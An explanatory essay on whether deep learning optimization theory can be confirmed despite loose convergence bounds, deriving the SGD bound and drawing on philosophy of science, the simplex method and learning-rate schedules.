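# When deep learning optimization theory counts as confirmed despite loose bounds

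## What does a convergence bound say about training a neural network?

Deep learning optimization theory is the mathematical study of how training changes a neural network's weights and how quickly it reduces the network's errors. It usually produces convergence bounds, which are proved upper limits on how far training is from its goal after a given number of steps. Engineers would like to use these bounds to choose settings before an expensive run, and safety researchers would like to use similar theorems to predict how training will affect a model's behavior. But most of the theorems assume conditions that real training doesn't meet, and the bounds they give are often far too large to be useful. Even when a proof is correct, we still need evidence that the theorem describes the networks people train.

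### Loss, gradients and steps

Training needs a loss, a single number for how badly the network's outputs fit the data. Sun (2019), in *Optimization for deep learning*, defines it as the average distance between the network's prediction and the right answer over all training examples. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Minimizing this loss is the same as making the observed data as probable as possible, and Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, derives losses of this type from that principle. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats.

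The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. If xₜ stands for all the weights after t steps and gₜ for the gradient there, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γgₜ

where γ is the learning rate, or step size. A learning-rate schedule is a rule for changing γ during training. A full-batch gradient uses the whole dataset at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random sample instead, a mini-batch, which gives a noisy gradient that is right on average.

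Large models rarely train with plain SGD. Most use some version of Adam, which replaces the raw gradient with a running average of past gradients and adapts the step size for each weight separately. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the variant AdamW was the unchallenged default for nearly a decade, until some large projects, including DeepSeek-V4, adopted a newer method called Muon. The bound derived below is for SGD and does not automatically apply to these other methods. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple problem in which the loss is the squared distance to a data point that randomly takes one of two values. SGD with suitably shrinking steps converges to the minimum. Adam does so at every batch size only if the two values are equally likely.

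### Convexity and smoothness

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. For a differentiable function f this amounts to

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ for all x and y

where ∇f(x) is the gradient at x and the angle brackets denote the inner product. In words, the tangent at any point stays at or below the function everywhere. A convex function has no bad local minima for training to get stuck in. Smoothness is a limit on how fast the gradient can change: f is L-smooth if ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, count these two among the most common assumptions in the field.

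Some useful models have convex losses, such as logistic regression, a standard classifier with no hidden layers, which Ye works through. Adding a second layer is enough to lose convexity. The smallest two-layer network multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v. If it is trained to return the input 1 unchanged, its loss is (uv − 1)². This loss is zero at u = v = 1 and at u = v = −1, but it is 1 at the midpoint u = v = 0, where a convex function would have to be zero or lower. The curvature in the direction of u is 2v², which has no upper limit, so the loss has no finite global smoothness constant L either. Sun makes the same point about neural networks in general.

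### Deriving the standard bound

The standard bound for SGD requires convexity and a cap on the size of the gradients, but not smoothness. The proof below follows Garrigos and Gower's *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023). Let z be weights that minimize the loss, let D = ‖x₀ − z‖ be the distance from the starting weights to z, and choose G so that the average of ‖gₜ‖² never exceeds G². The learning rate γ stays fixed for T steps.

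The idea is to keep track of the squared distance to z. Inserting the update rule and expanding the square gives

‖xₜ₊₁ − z‖² = ‖xₜ − z‖² − 2γ⟨gₜ, xₜ − z⟩ + γ²‖gₜ‖²

Now average over the random choice of mini-batch, written E. The mini-batch gradient averages out to the true gradient, and convexity makes ⟨∇f(xₜ), xₜ − z⟩ at least as large as f(xₜ) − f(z), the excess loss at step t. The last term is at most γ²G². Hence

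E‖xₜ₊₁ − z‖² ≤ E‖xₜ − z‖² − 2γE[f(xₜ) − f(z)] + γ²G²

So a step taken at high loss brings the weights closer to z on average, apart from a penalty of γ²G² for the length of the step. Adding up these inequalities over all T steps cancels every intermediate distance. The final squared distance cannot be negative, so dropping it is safe, and what remains is

2γ Σ E[f(xₜ) − f(z)] ≤ D² + Tγ²G²

Dividing by 2γT gives the bound:

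average excess loss ≤ D²/(2γT) + γG²/2

Because f is convex, the same limit holds for the loss at the average of all the weights visited. It does not automatically hold for the final weights, which people deploy, so these need a separate last-iterate bound. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* that this bound resembles real loss curves much more closely.

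As γ grows, the first term of the bound falls and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives the learning rate that minimizes the bound, γ = D/(G√T). Each term then equals DG/(2√T), and the bound becomes DG/√T. Defazio and Mishchenko (2023) note in *Learning-Rate-Free Learning by D-Adaptation* that this convergence rate is optimal in the worst case for convex functions with bounded gradients, so a faster guarantee would need stronger assumptions.

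The proof uses convexity only in the inequality that compares each visited xₜ with z. *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (Bu, Xu and Mao, 2026) observes that this inequality has to hold only along the path that training takes. A loss that is non-convex elsewhere could still obey the bound.

### The level of the bound and its dependence on T

Suppose that G = 1 and that training runs for 10,000 steps at the best learning rate. If D is 100, the bound is 100 × 1/√10,000, or 1 nat. If D is 1,000, it is 10 nats. Longer runs give smaller values:

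| Steps T | Best γ if D = 100 | Bound if D = 100 | Best γ if D = 1,000 | Bound if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 nat | 10 | 10 nats |
| 40,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 nats | 5 | 5 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 nats | 1 | 1 nat |

For a language model, the 10-nat bound is for practical purposes what theorists call vacuous, meaning so loose that it permits every outcome that could occur. It limits the excess over the lowest attainable loss. If that lowest loss is at least 0.8 nats, which seems a safe assumption for ordinary text, a model that guesses uniformly over 50,000 tokens for the entire run satisfies the bound.

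Even a bound of one nat is very coarse compared with the differences engineers care about. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports final losses near 3.3 nats for language models with 130 million parameters. In one of its tables, the loss ranges only from 3.296 to 3.334 across fourteen Muon settings, so a guarantee of being within 1 nat of the best loss cannot distinguish any of them.

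In every column of the table, quadrupling the number of steps halves both the bound and the best learning rate, whatever the values of D and G. The bound shrinks at the same rate even when γ is badly chosen. Garrigos and Gower show that setting γ = 1/√T, which requires no knowledge of the problem, gives a bound of (D² + G²)/(2√T). With D = 100 and T = 10,000, that is about 50 nats instead of 1, which is too large to be useful, but it still halves when T quadruples.

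An upper limit can fall at a different rate from the quantity it limits, so the theorem alone doesn't show that real excess loss falls as 1/√T or that engineers should shrink the learning rate in the same proportion. Those conclusions also require the bound and the real excess loss to stay roughly in proportion. There is some evidence that they do. Bu and colleagues fitted a law in which the learning rate scales as 1/√T and extrapolated it to runs up to 80 times longer. *Universal scaling law* (2026) reports that, under the same scaling, suitably rescaled loss curves from runs of different sizes overlap. But Bu and colleagues also list exponents from 0.125 to 0.70 that other teams had fitted for the learning rate, so the value of one half is not settled.

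### A guarantee is different from a forecast

The bound applies to a whole class of problems. For every convex function whose gradients have norm at most G, and every starting point at distance D from a minimum, the average excess loss after T steps is at most DG/√T. This differs from a forecast, which predicts the result of a single run, for example that a particular network trained on a particular dataset will finish at a loss of 3.3 nats, give or take 0.05.

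A small example shows how far the bound can be from the actual loss. Let the loss be f(x) = x²/200 for a single weight x that starts at 100. The slope never exceeds 1 on the way down, so D = 100 and G = 1, and the bound on the average excess loss after 10,000 steps at γ = 1 is 1 nat. Each step multiplies x by 0.99, so the actual average is 0.25 nats and the final excess loss is below 10⁻⁸⁰. With 40,000 steps at γ = 0.5, the bound falls to 0.5 nats and the actual average to 0.125. The bound is four times the average in both runs, but it has the right dependence on T. As a forecast of the final loss, it would be wrong about both the level and the dependence on T, although it holds as a guarantee in both runs.

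Computer scientists know this gap from the analysis of algorithms. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, lists performance prediction as only one of several goals of such analysis, and judges that worst-case results predict accurately only when an algorithm behaves much the same on all inputs of a given size. His most famous counterexample is the simplex method, a 1940s procedure for optimizing a linear function under linear constraints. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems on which it takes exponentially many steps, but in practice it routinely handles millions of variables. "It has always run fast, and nobody's seen it not be fast," the researcher Sophie Huiberts told Quanta Magazine in *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025). Worst-case bounds can even mislead people about which method to choose, since the ellipsoid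 method was the first proved to solve these problems in polynomial time but is not competitive with simplex in practice. Roughgarden counts neural network training among similar mysteries, because theorists used to dismiss such non-convex problems as intractable, yet gradient methods often solve them quickly.

This difference also affects what an experiment can show. A real network is outside the class that the SGD bound covers, so a run that exceeded the bound would not refute the theorem. A run that stayed under 10 nats would not support it either, because almost any run would. A forecast of 3.3 nats is easier to prove wrong, since a final loss of either 2.9 or 3.7 would count against it.

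### Unknown constants, full batches and tables

An uncontrolled constant is a quantity in a bound that nobody knows in advance and that the theory does not usefully limit. The starting distance D is one example. Measuring it requires the ideal weights, which training is meant to find. *Making SGD Parameter-Free* (2022) points out that the ideal step size cannot be computed even in hindsight, because D is still unknown after the run. For a neural network, it is also unclear which distance to measure, since the loss can have infinitely many minima. Defazio and Mishchenko describe the usual workaround, which is to try a range of learning rates and keep the one that works best.

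Another shortfall is the reliance on full-batch gradients. On a dataset of a million images, full-batch gradient descent processes every image before it updates the weights once. Training with mini-batches of 250 updates them 4,000 times in the same pass, each time in a direction slightly different from the one the full-batch gradient would give. A theorem about full-batch training, such as the one showing that training on a quadratic loss becomes unstable once the curvature exceeds 2/η (where η is another common symbol for the learning rate), may not apply to mini-batch training. The SGD bound above does allow for mini-batches, but it lumps all their noise into G.

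In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. A tabular policy has a separate adjustable number for every action in every state, so changing the numbers for one state doesn't affect the others. Many theorems about policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that led to reward, assume a tabular policy. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. With 50,000 possible tokens, a table covering only texts ten tokens long would need about 10⁴⁷ rows. A real model uses one shared set of weights for all texts, so training it to refuse one request can also change how it answers thousands of others.

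## What would confirm or refute a theory whose bounds are loose?

An experiment can test the claim that the SGD bound describes a particular training run, but it can't refute the bound itself. That claim always needs extra assumptions.

To get from the bound to the prediction that four times as many steps will halve the excess loss, a researcher has to assume that the real excess loss stays in proportion to the bound, that the optimizer behaves enough like SGD, and that both runs use equally good learning rates. The researcher also needs to know the lowest attainable loss to calculate the excess, because training measures only the total loss. Suppose the loss is 3.5 nats after T steps and 3.3 nats after 4T steps. If the lowest attainable loss is 3.1, the excess falls from 0.4 to 0.2, as predicted. If it is 2.9, the excess falls by only a third, from 0.6 to 0.4, and the same measurements count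 against the theory.

Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, the psychologist Meehl (1978) writes it as (T·A·C) → O, meaning that a theory T, auxiliary assumptions A and experimental conditions C together imply an observation O. If O does not occur, it follows only that at least one of the three is false. Meehl thought this problem was worse in psychology than in physics, because psychologists have trouble testing their auxiliary assumptions separately. A physicist who uses a cyclotron can rely on a well-tested theory of how cyclotrons work.

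*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training of a neural network. They can therefore check many auxiliary assumptions directly, but not those about the lowest attainable loss.

When a prediction fails, the theory's defender can always blame an auxiliary assumption. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (Buchholz and Raidl, 2022) summarizes a limit proposed by the philosopher Imre Lakatos: changing an auxiliary is acceptable if the theory then explains more than before, and unacceptable if the change merely reinterprets the failure. Someone who says "the prediction failed because the run used Adam" should be willing to predict that it will hold for the same network under SGD. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), Meehl argues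 that this kind of defense is worthwhile only for a theory with "money in the bank", meaning past predictions that would have been strange coincidences if the theory were wrong.

### Risky predictions

Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, holds that a successful prediction supports a theory only if it was risky, meaning that someone without the theory would have expected a different result. He contrasts Einstein's theory of gravity with the psychology of Freud and Adler. Followers of Freud or Adler could explain a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one with equal ease, so neither case could count against their theories. Einstein's theory implied that the sun would shift the apparent positions of nearby stars by a calculable amount, and Eddington's eclipse expedition of 1919 might have found no shift. Popper adds in a footnote that a classical theory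 of light could produce about half the effect, so deciding between the two theories required measuring the size of the shift.

Meehl illustrates degrees of risk with an imaginary theory of the weather. Nobody is impressed if it predicts rain sometime in April, or more rain in April than in May. Predicting rain on exactly 7 of the 30 days is a little better. Naming the 7 days is much better, since there are about two million ways to choose them, and giving the rainfall in inches for each day is better still. A run that stays below a 10-nat bound is weak evidence for the theory behind the bound, like rain sometime in April.

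Predictions of direction alone are also weak. *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (Meehl, 1967) describes data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, in which 91% of the pairs among 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order and an interest in woodworking, had a statistically significant relationship. Because almost any two groups differ at least a little, a false theory that predicts only which group will score higher has about an even chance of success, given enough data. More precise measurement makes that test easier to pass but makes a numerical prediction harder to satisfy. A claim that one optimizer beats another by some unspecified amount is weak for the same reason, since enough repeated runs will nearly always show a difference between them.

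An engineer about to start an expensive training run can't learn from Popper's account whether a theory that passed its earlier tests is likely to hold in the next one. Popper denied that evidence ever gives a theory inductive support and, as Norton explains in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, wanted to rebuild scientific reasoning from deduction alone. The engineer's question can't be answered without some form of induction, and probability theory offers one.

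### How much is a successful prediction worth?

Suppose a theory predicts that the final loss will lie between 3.25 and 3.35 nats, with all values in that range equally likely. A rival theory spreads its probability evenly from 2.5 to 4.5 nats. If the loss comes out at 3.31, its probability density is 1/0.1 = 10 per nat under the first theory and 1/2 = 0.5 per nat under the rival. The likelihood ratio is 10/0.5 = 20, so this result multiplies the odds in favor of the first theory by 20. Someone who began with odds of 10 to 1 against it should end with odds of 2 to 1 in favor.

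A vaguer prediction gains less support from a hit. With a window of width 0.5 the ratio drops to 4, and with a width of 1 it drops to 2. If the window covers the rival's whole range, a hit is certain under both theories and favors neither. Meehl later proposed an index based on the same idea, which compares the width of the predicted interval with the range of results that seemed possible beforehand. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* describes his approach.

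So far we have assumed that the theory predicts a result inside the window with certainty, so a miss would refute it. In practice, an auxiliary assumption may be wrong. Suppose this happens with probability a, and that the theory then predicts no better than the rival. The chance of a hit becomes (1 − a) + 0.05a under the theory, compared with 0.05 under the rival, and the chance of a miss becomes 0.95a, compared with 0.95 under the rival.

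| Chance that an auxiliary fails | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 to 1 in favor | refuted |
| 10% | 18.1 to 1 in favor | 10 to 1 against |
| 50% | 10.5 to 1 in favor | 2 to 1 against |
| 90% | 2.9 to 1 in favor | 1.1 to 1 against |

When the auxiliary assumptions are as likely to fail as to hold, a correct prediction is still good evidence for the theory, while a failed one is only weak evidence against it. Meehl worried that researchers who celebrate a success but keep the theory after a failure are playing "heads I win, tails you lose". He still thought the practice reasonable, because errors in a wrong theory and wrong auxiliaries would rarely cancel to give the right number. The table supports him, but it also shows that a correct prediction becomes weaker evidence as doubt about the auxiliaries grows.

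The factor of 20 also depends on which rival the theory is compared with. Few engineers know so little that they would consider every value in a 2-nat range equally likely. If they can fit a curve to smaller runs and extrapolate it to 3.3, the curve predicts the result as well as the theory does, and the result is not evidence for one over the other.

### Severe tests

According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a theory passes a severe test when it agrees with the data and would probably have disagreed with them if it were false. In the example above, the even-spread rival would land outside the window 95% of the time, so the test is severe against that rival. Staying under a 10-nat bound is not a severe test, because a false theory would probably pass it too.

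Mayo's blog post *Heads I win, tails you lose?* applies this to failures too, and criticizes both Popper and Meehl. If the 1919 expedition had found no shift in the stars' apparent positions, astronomers would have blamed the difficulty of measuring so small an effect, and Mayo thinks they would have been right. A test can have little chance of detecting a real effect. An experiment with three noisy training runs may likewise miss a difference of 0.01 nats, so failing to find one is weak evidence against a theory that predicts it.

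Bayesian critics object that severity ignores how plausible the theory was before the test. Suppose that only 1 in 100 proposed theories of training is correct, that correct theories always pass a certain test, and that 5% of false ones pass by luck. Out of 100 theories, about six will pass, and only one of them will be correct. Passing therefore raises the probability that a theory is correct from 1% to about 17%, which is a large gain but a poor basis for an expensive decision. Judging severity also requires considering particular ways the theory could be wrong, and nobody has a full list of these for neural networks.

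### Predictions and results already known

The two losses of 3.5 and 3.3 nats would fit the 1/√T law if the lowest attainable loss were 3.1. But a researcher who doesn't know this floor can choose 3.1 because it makes the law fit, and almost any two falling losses can be matched this way. The fit is an accommodation, since the researcher adjusted the theory to results already in hand. A third run would test the law, because with the floor fixed at 3.1, the law implies a loss of 3.2 after 16T steps, which can turn out to be wrong.

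Even this test is weaker than it looks. If the excess loss fell as 1/T instead, the same two measurements would imply 3.25 nats for the third run, and if it fell as 1/T^¼, about 3.16. A prediction of 3.2 ± 0.05 would cover all three laws. A correct prediction would be impressive compared with an uninformed guess, but it could not show that the exponent was one half.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) that it doesn't matter in itself whether a theory came before or after the data that support it. The danger is overfitting, in which a flexible theory matches the noise in the data used to build it. Correctly predicting new data is a sign that the theory hasn't done this. If its author guarded against overfitting in other ways, such as by penalizing every extra parameter, the data used to build the theory may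 support it as well as new data would.

The orbit of Mercury is the best-known case of a theory being confirmed by evidence that was already known. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein explained the drift in 1915, and physicists count this as strong evidence for general relativity because the theory had no adjustable constant that he could have tuned to fit it. So the number of free parameters matters more than whether the evidence was known first. Popper made a related point about simplicity, which Buchholz and Raidl explain with curves. A straight line is easier to refute than a parabola because parabolas include straight lines as a special case.

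A theorist who has already seen the loss curves can also choose among several bounds, definitions of sharpness and ways of averaging the weights, and report the combination that fits best. This freedom is harder to notice because none of the choices appears as a constant in the final formula. It is a practical reason to prefer predictions fixed in advance, even if Hitchcock and Sober are right about the principle.

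### Making false assumptions more realistic

Every theory in this field contains idealizations, which are assumptions known to be false but needed for the analysis. Ronald Laymon proposed in the 1980s that such a theory gains support if making its idealizations more realistic improves its predictions, and loses support if it doesn't.

For example, the schoolbook formula for a pendulum's period assumes very small swings. For a swing of 60 degrees to each side, it gives a period 6.8% too short. Adding the first correction for the size of the swing cuts the error to 0.4%, and adding the second cuts it to 0.03%. This steady improvement suggests that the original error came from assuming small swings and that the underlying mechanics is sound.

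But errors can cancel. If the pendulum has a heavy rod, treating the rod as weightless makes the predicted period too long, which may hide the error from assuming small swings, which makes it too short. Correcting only one assumption would then make the prediction worse, although the mechanics is still right. Laymon's test works best when researchers can change several idealizations separately. For neural networks, making an experiment less realistic is often easier than proving a more realistic theorem. Researchers can, for instance, train on the full batch and then return to mini-batches.

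John Norton distinguishes two things that the word "idealization" usually covers. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system. An idealization, in his narrower sense, is a second, imaginary system whose properties the theorist attributes to the real one. The difference matters most when a theorist takes something to infinity. For example, suppose an egg-shaped solid with a circular cross-section gets longer while its radius at the middle stays at 1. The ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The obvious infinite system is an endless cylinder of radius 1, for which the ratio is exactly 2. Someone who studied only the cylinder would get the wrong ratio for every very long egg.

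Theories of infinitely wide networks face this risk because the infinite network may lack a property that every large finite network has. A theorist can use Norton's distinction to recognize the problem, but measuring the size of the error in a real network still takes an experiment at several widths.

### Agreement between different models

If false assumptions are unavoidable, perhaps we can trust a conclusion more when several models with different false assumptions lead to it. The biologist Richard Levins argued this about population models in 1966, because he thought a result that appears in all of them probably doesn't depend on the simplifications of any one model.

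Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models proves a result only if at least one of the models is true, and nobody knew whether any of Levins's models was. The models might all share the same mistake. For example, three analyses of SGD could agree on a learning rate because they all treat the noise as independent from one step to the next. Michael Weisberg later defended Levins with the more modest claim that comparing models helps researchers find the common structure that produces the result. They then need ordinary evidence that the real system has this structure. On this view, experimenters can use agreement between theorems to decide what to measure, but they still have to measure it.

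### The simplex method as a precedent

Computer scientists have spent half a century trying to explain why the simplex method is fast. The constraints of a linear program enclose a region with flat sides, called facets, and a best solution, if one exists, can normally be found at a corner. The textbook version of the method moves from corner to corner along the edges, using a pivot rule to choose each edge. It therefore takes at least as many steps as the shortest path along the edges from its starting corner to a best one.

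Warren Hirsch asked whether n − d steps along edges are always enough to connect two corners of a polytope with n facets in d dimensions. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5%, so a limit polynomial in n and d remained possible. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a disproof of this weaker conjecture on November 24, 2026. As a result, no pivot rule that moves from corner to corner along edges can guarantee a polynomial number of steps.

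The new theorem is correct, but it has hardly any consequences for people who use simplex. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) relays an AI system's estimate that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions. More importantly, the theorem applies to an idealized algorithm that nobody runs. Real solvers shift the constraints or costs by small random amounts, so they don't visit exact corners, and Huiberts and her coauthors had already proved that a version of simplex with shifted constraints takes polynomial time.

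Theorists proved in the 1970s and 1980s that the simplex method is fast on average for random problems. Spielman and Teng write in *Smoothed analysis of algorithms* that this was not thought to explain its performance in practice. They proposed a compromise in which an adversary chooses the problem, and Gaussian noise of size σ then perturbs every number in it. According to *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025), their first bound on the running time was of order σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶, where d is the number of variables and n the number of constraints. For 100 variables, 200 constraints and σ = 0.01, this is about 10³⁶⁸ if the hidden constant is 1. The 2025 paper lowers the bound to order σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4) steps, or about 60 million in this example. Real solvers typically take a number of steps that grows only linearly with the size of the problem.

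*Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black, Huiberts and colleagues, 2025) raises objections that apply to the tighter bound as much as to the original. In most practical problems fewer than 0.1% of the entries are nonzero, but the noise makes all of them nonzero. The bound improves as the noise grows, which suggests that less precise data should make solvers faster, yet solver manuals recommend maximum precision because imprecise data can slow solvers down. Theorists also disagree about what σ represents. Some read it as rounding error, some as measurement error, and others say it only shows how fragile the worst cases are. Bach and colleagues argue that this flexibility is a weakness when smoothed analysis is judged as a scientific theory.

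In the alternative, by-the-book analysis, the researchers chose their assumptions before the proof. They read textbooks, source code and manuals, interviewed developers, and measured the mean width, a geometric property, on standard benchmark problems. They then proved a bound in terms of quantities that can be estimated in practice. The analysis also gives the first theoretical explanation for an earlier observation that larger random shifts work better. The model still assumes exact arithmetic and a pivot rule chosen for mathematical convenience.

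Yet the new bound isn't noticeably tighter. For the same 100 variables and 200 constraints, with a typical solver tolerance of 10⁻⁶, a mean width of 8, and the hidden constant again set to 1, it comes to roughly 90 million steps. A theory can therefore become a better explanation without a tighter bound, in this case because its assumptions match real solvers more closely. A riskier test would change the size of the random shifts and check whether the number of steps follows the formula, in which quadrupling the shifts roughly halves the bound.

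Roughgarden distinguishes two kinds of performance prediction. A theorist can work like a natural scientist, taking the speed of the simplex algorithm as a fact and looking for a model that explains it, or like an engineer, who wants to know whether an algorithm will do well in a new application. Roughgarden's other goals for theory are ranking algorithms and inspiring new ones. He gives worst-case analysis a middling grade for ranking but high marks for inspiration, since it has led researchers to thousands of new algorithms. A useful algorithm is therefore not enough to confirm the theory that inspired it.

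### Bounds or average-case predictions?

Simon and colleagues want deep learning theorists to stop emphasizing worst-case guarantees. They argue that classical theory worked well for simple, convex models, but that neural networks train and generalize better than it can guarantee or explain. They propose a "learning mechanics" modeled on physics, which would predict the average behavior of coarse quantities such as the loss and the sharpness. Experiments could refute these predictions.

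They list seven requirements for such a theory. It should be fundamental, so that any temporary assumptions about the weights or the training process are eventually derived from first principles. It should be mathematical and predictive, with quantitative claims that simple, repeatable experiments can check. It should be comprehensive enough to cover training, internal representations and final weights in one picture, without describing every detail. It should also be intuitive, useful to engineers and humble, meaning explicit about where it stops working.

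Some of these requirements concern evidence, and others concern what makes a theory worth having. Being intuitive is separate from being accurate, since an intuitive theory could be false and a formula could predict the loss of every run to three decimals without being intuitive. The requirements of prediction and humility contribute most to making a theory testable. Requiring derivation from first principles also helps, because it turns adjustable assumptions into consequences that can be shown false.

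The LessWrong post *The paper that killed deep learning theory* is mainly about the failure of classical generalization bounds, but in the comments its author also criticizes learning mechanics for having "dropped the level of ambition so much as to be uninteresting". The author expects a theory that explains large parts of deep learning either to offer a new insight comparable to relativity or quantum mechanics, or to overcome skepticism with interesting experimental results. One example is Lord Kelvin, who calculated that the sun was only about 20 million years old. He did not know about nuclear energy, and more work with the same classical physics would not have corrected his estimate.

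Another commenter replies that physicists understood the sun by combining partial theories, each of which explained little alone. The author later became slightly more positive after reading more of the work that Simon and colleagues cite. The complaint is about how much learning mechanics would explain if it succeeded. A modest theory can still have strong evidence, and it may be all an engineer needs to choose a learning rate. Predicting whether a model will behave safely is more demanding, partly because a wrong answer could do much more harm.

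### A checklist for the cases

The standards above disagree about why evidence supports a theory, but they lead to similar practical questions. The following six can be put to any theory of training, whether its bounds are tight or loose:

1. Did the researchers fix the prediction, including the choice of bound and the measure of success, before they saw the results?
2. How many free parameters did they fit, and did any data remain to test the theory afterward?
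3. Do serious rivals, including simple curves fitted to earlier runs, predict something different?
4. Did anyone measure the intermediate quantities in the argument, such as gradient sizes or sharpness, as well as the final loss?
5. Does the error shrink when the assumptions become more realistic?
6. Did the theorists state where the theory should stop working, and does it fail there and hold elsewhere?

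## What can a bound predict about learning-rate schedules when its constants are unknown?

Learning-rate schedules are a good first case for this checklist because a bound with unknown constants still gives definite numbers for them. For years the usual choice for large language models was the cosine schedule, in which the learning rate follows half a cosine wave from its peak to zero or near zero. The curve depends on the planned number of steps, so a team that later decides to train for longer can't simply carry on. The warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD) avoids this problem by holding the learning rate constant after a short warmup, then lowering it to zero in a final cooldown, often 10 or 20% of the run. The loss under WSD stays higher than under cosine for most of the run, then drops sharply during the cooldown and finishes at about the same level.

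Engineers found all this by trial and error. Schaipp and colleagues then noticed that a bound for convex losses has nearly the same shape as the loss curves of real language models, including the sharp drop. They set the bound's constants, D and G, to 1 because nobody knows their real values.

### The last-iterate bound

The SGD bound derived earlier limits the average loss over a run, but engineers deploy the final weights. Defazio, Cutkosky and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements*, proved a bound on the final loss that works for any schedule. Write the learning rate at step t as γηₜ, where the schedule ηₜ lies between 0 and 1 and the base rate γ sets its height. Let Sₖ be the sum of ηₜ from step k to the last step T, and let Qₖ be the sum of ηₜ² over the same steps. For a convex loss with gradients capped at G,

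E[f(x_T) − f(z)] ≤ D²/(2γS₁) + (γG²/2) × [Q₁/S₁ + Σ ηₖQₖ/(SₖSₖ₊₁)]

where the sum runs over k from 1 to T − 1.

The first term reflects the distance from the starting point to the minimum, and it shrinks as the learning rates add up. Q₁/S₁ is the penalty for long steps and also appears in the bound on the average loss. The remaining sum is added because this bound covers the final loss instead of the average. The proof obtains that sum by repeating the earlier argument with a visited point xₖ in place of the minimum z, which makes the starting distance zero. The proof therefore needs convexity between pairs of visited points as well as toward the minimum.

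This bound is looser than the best one available. For linear decay, in which the learning rate falls in a straight line from its peak to zero, it is about 2DG/√T. With a different proof, Defazio and colleagues get half that, the best possible guarantee for this class of problems. They give the looser version because it is easy to apply to any schedule. *Exact Last-Iterate Bounds and Optimal Stepsizes for Proximal Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that linear decay also has the best leading constant for a related class of convex problems. A slightly different schedule improves the bound for that class, but only in terms smaller than the leading one by a factor of order T.

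### Why D and G cancel

For a given schedule and run length T, the bound has the form aD²/γ + bγG², where γ is the base learning rate and a and b depend only on the schedule and T. The best base rate is (D/G)√(a/b), and the bound at that rate is 2DG√(ab). If D is ten times larger than estimated, both quantities are ten times larger for every schedule, so the ratio of either quantity between two schedules stays the same.

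At the best base learning rate, the bound at each step is DG times a number that depends only on the schedule, so setting D = G = 1 also preserves the shape of the curve and changes only its vertical scale.

For T = 50,000, the table uses long-run formulas from Bu and colleagues for the three decaying schedules and a formula from Schaipp and colleagues for the constant schedule. The last column gives the older bound on the average loss, using the base rate that minimizes that bound for each schedule.

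| Schedule | Best base rate, in units of D/(G√T) | Last-iterate bound, in units of DG/√T | Average-loss bound, in units of DG/√T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.28 | 3.52 | 1.00 |
| WSD with 20% cooldown | 0.51 | 2.16 | 1.03 |
| Cosine | 0.97 | 2.06 | 1.22 |
| Linear decay | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.15 |

The lowest attainable loss is still unknown, and it shifts the whole curve up or down. D and G cancel only if they are the same under both schedules, but a different learning rate leads to different weights and may change the gradients. The bound also has to be about equally loose for both schedules. If the real excess loss were 10% of the bound under cosine but 5% under WSD, the ranking in the table would be wrong even though both bounds were valid.

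### Predictions of results already known

The first set of predictions concerns facts already published when Schaipp and colleagues made the comparison. In 2024, Hägele and colleagues reported that WSD matches cosine and that the best base rate for cosine is about twice that for WSD. Hägele also co-wrote the later paper, and the real loss curves in its main comparison reproduce his earlier ones.

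The bound gives a ratio between the two base rates of about 1.9 in the table and 1.96 in the simulations of Schaipp and colleagues, and it gives final values for the two schedules within 5% of each other. It also implies that the best base rate falls as 1/√T, which agrees with earlier measurements. The bound is lowest when the cosine schedule ends exactly at the last step, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended in 2022 based on experiments.

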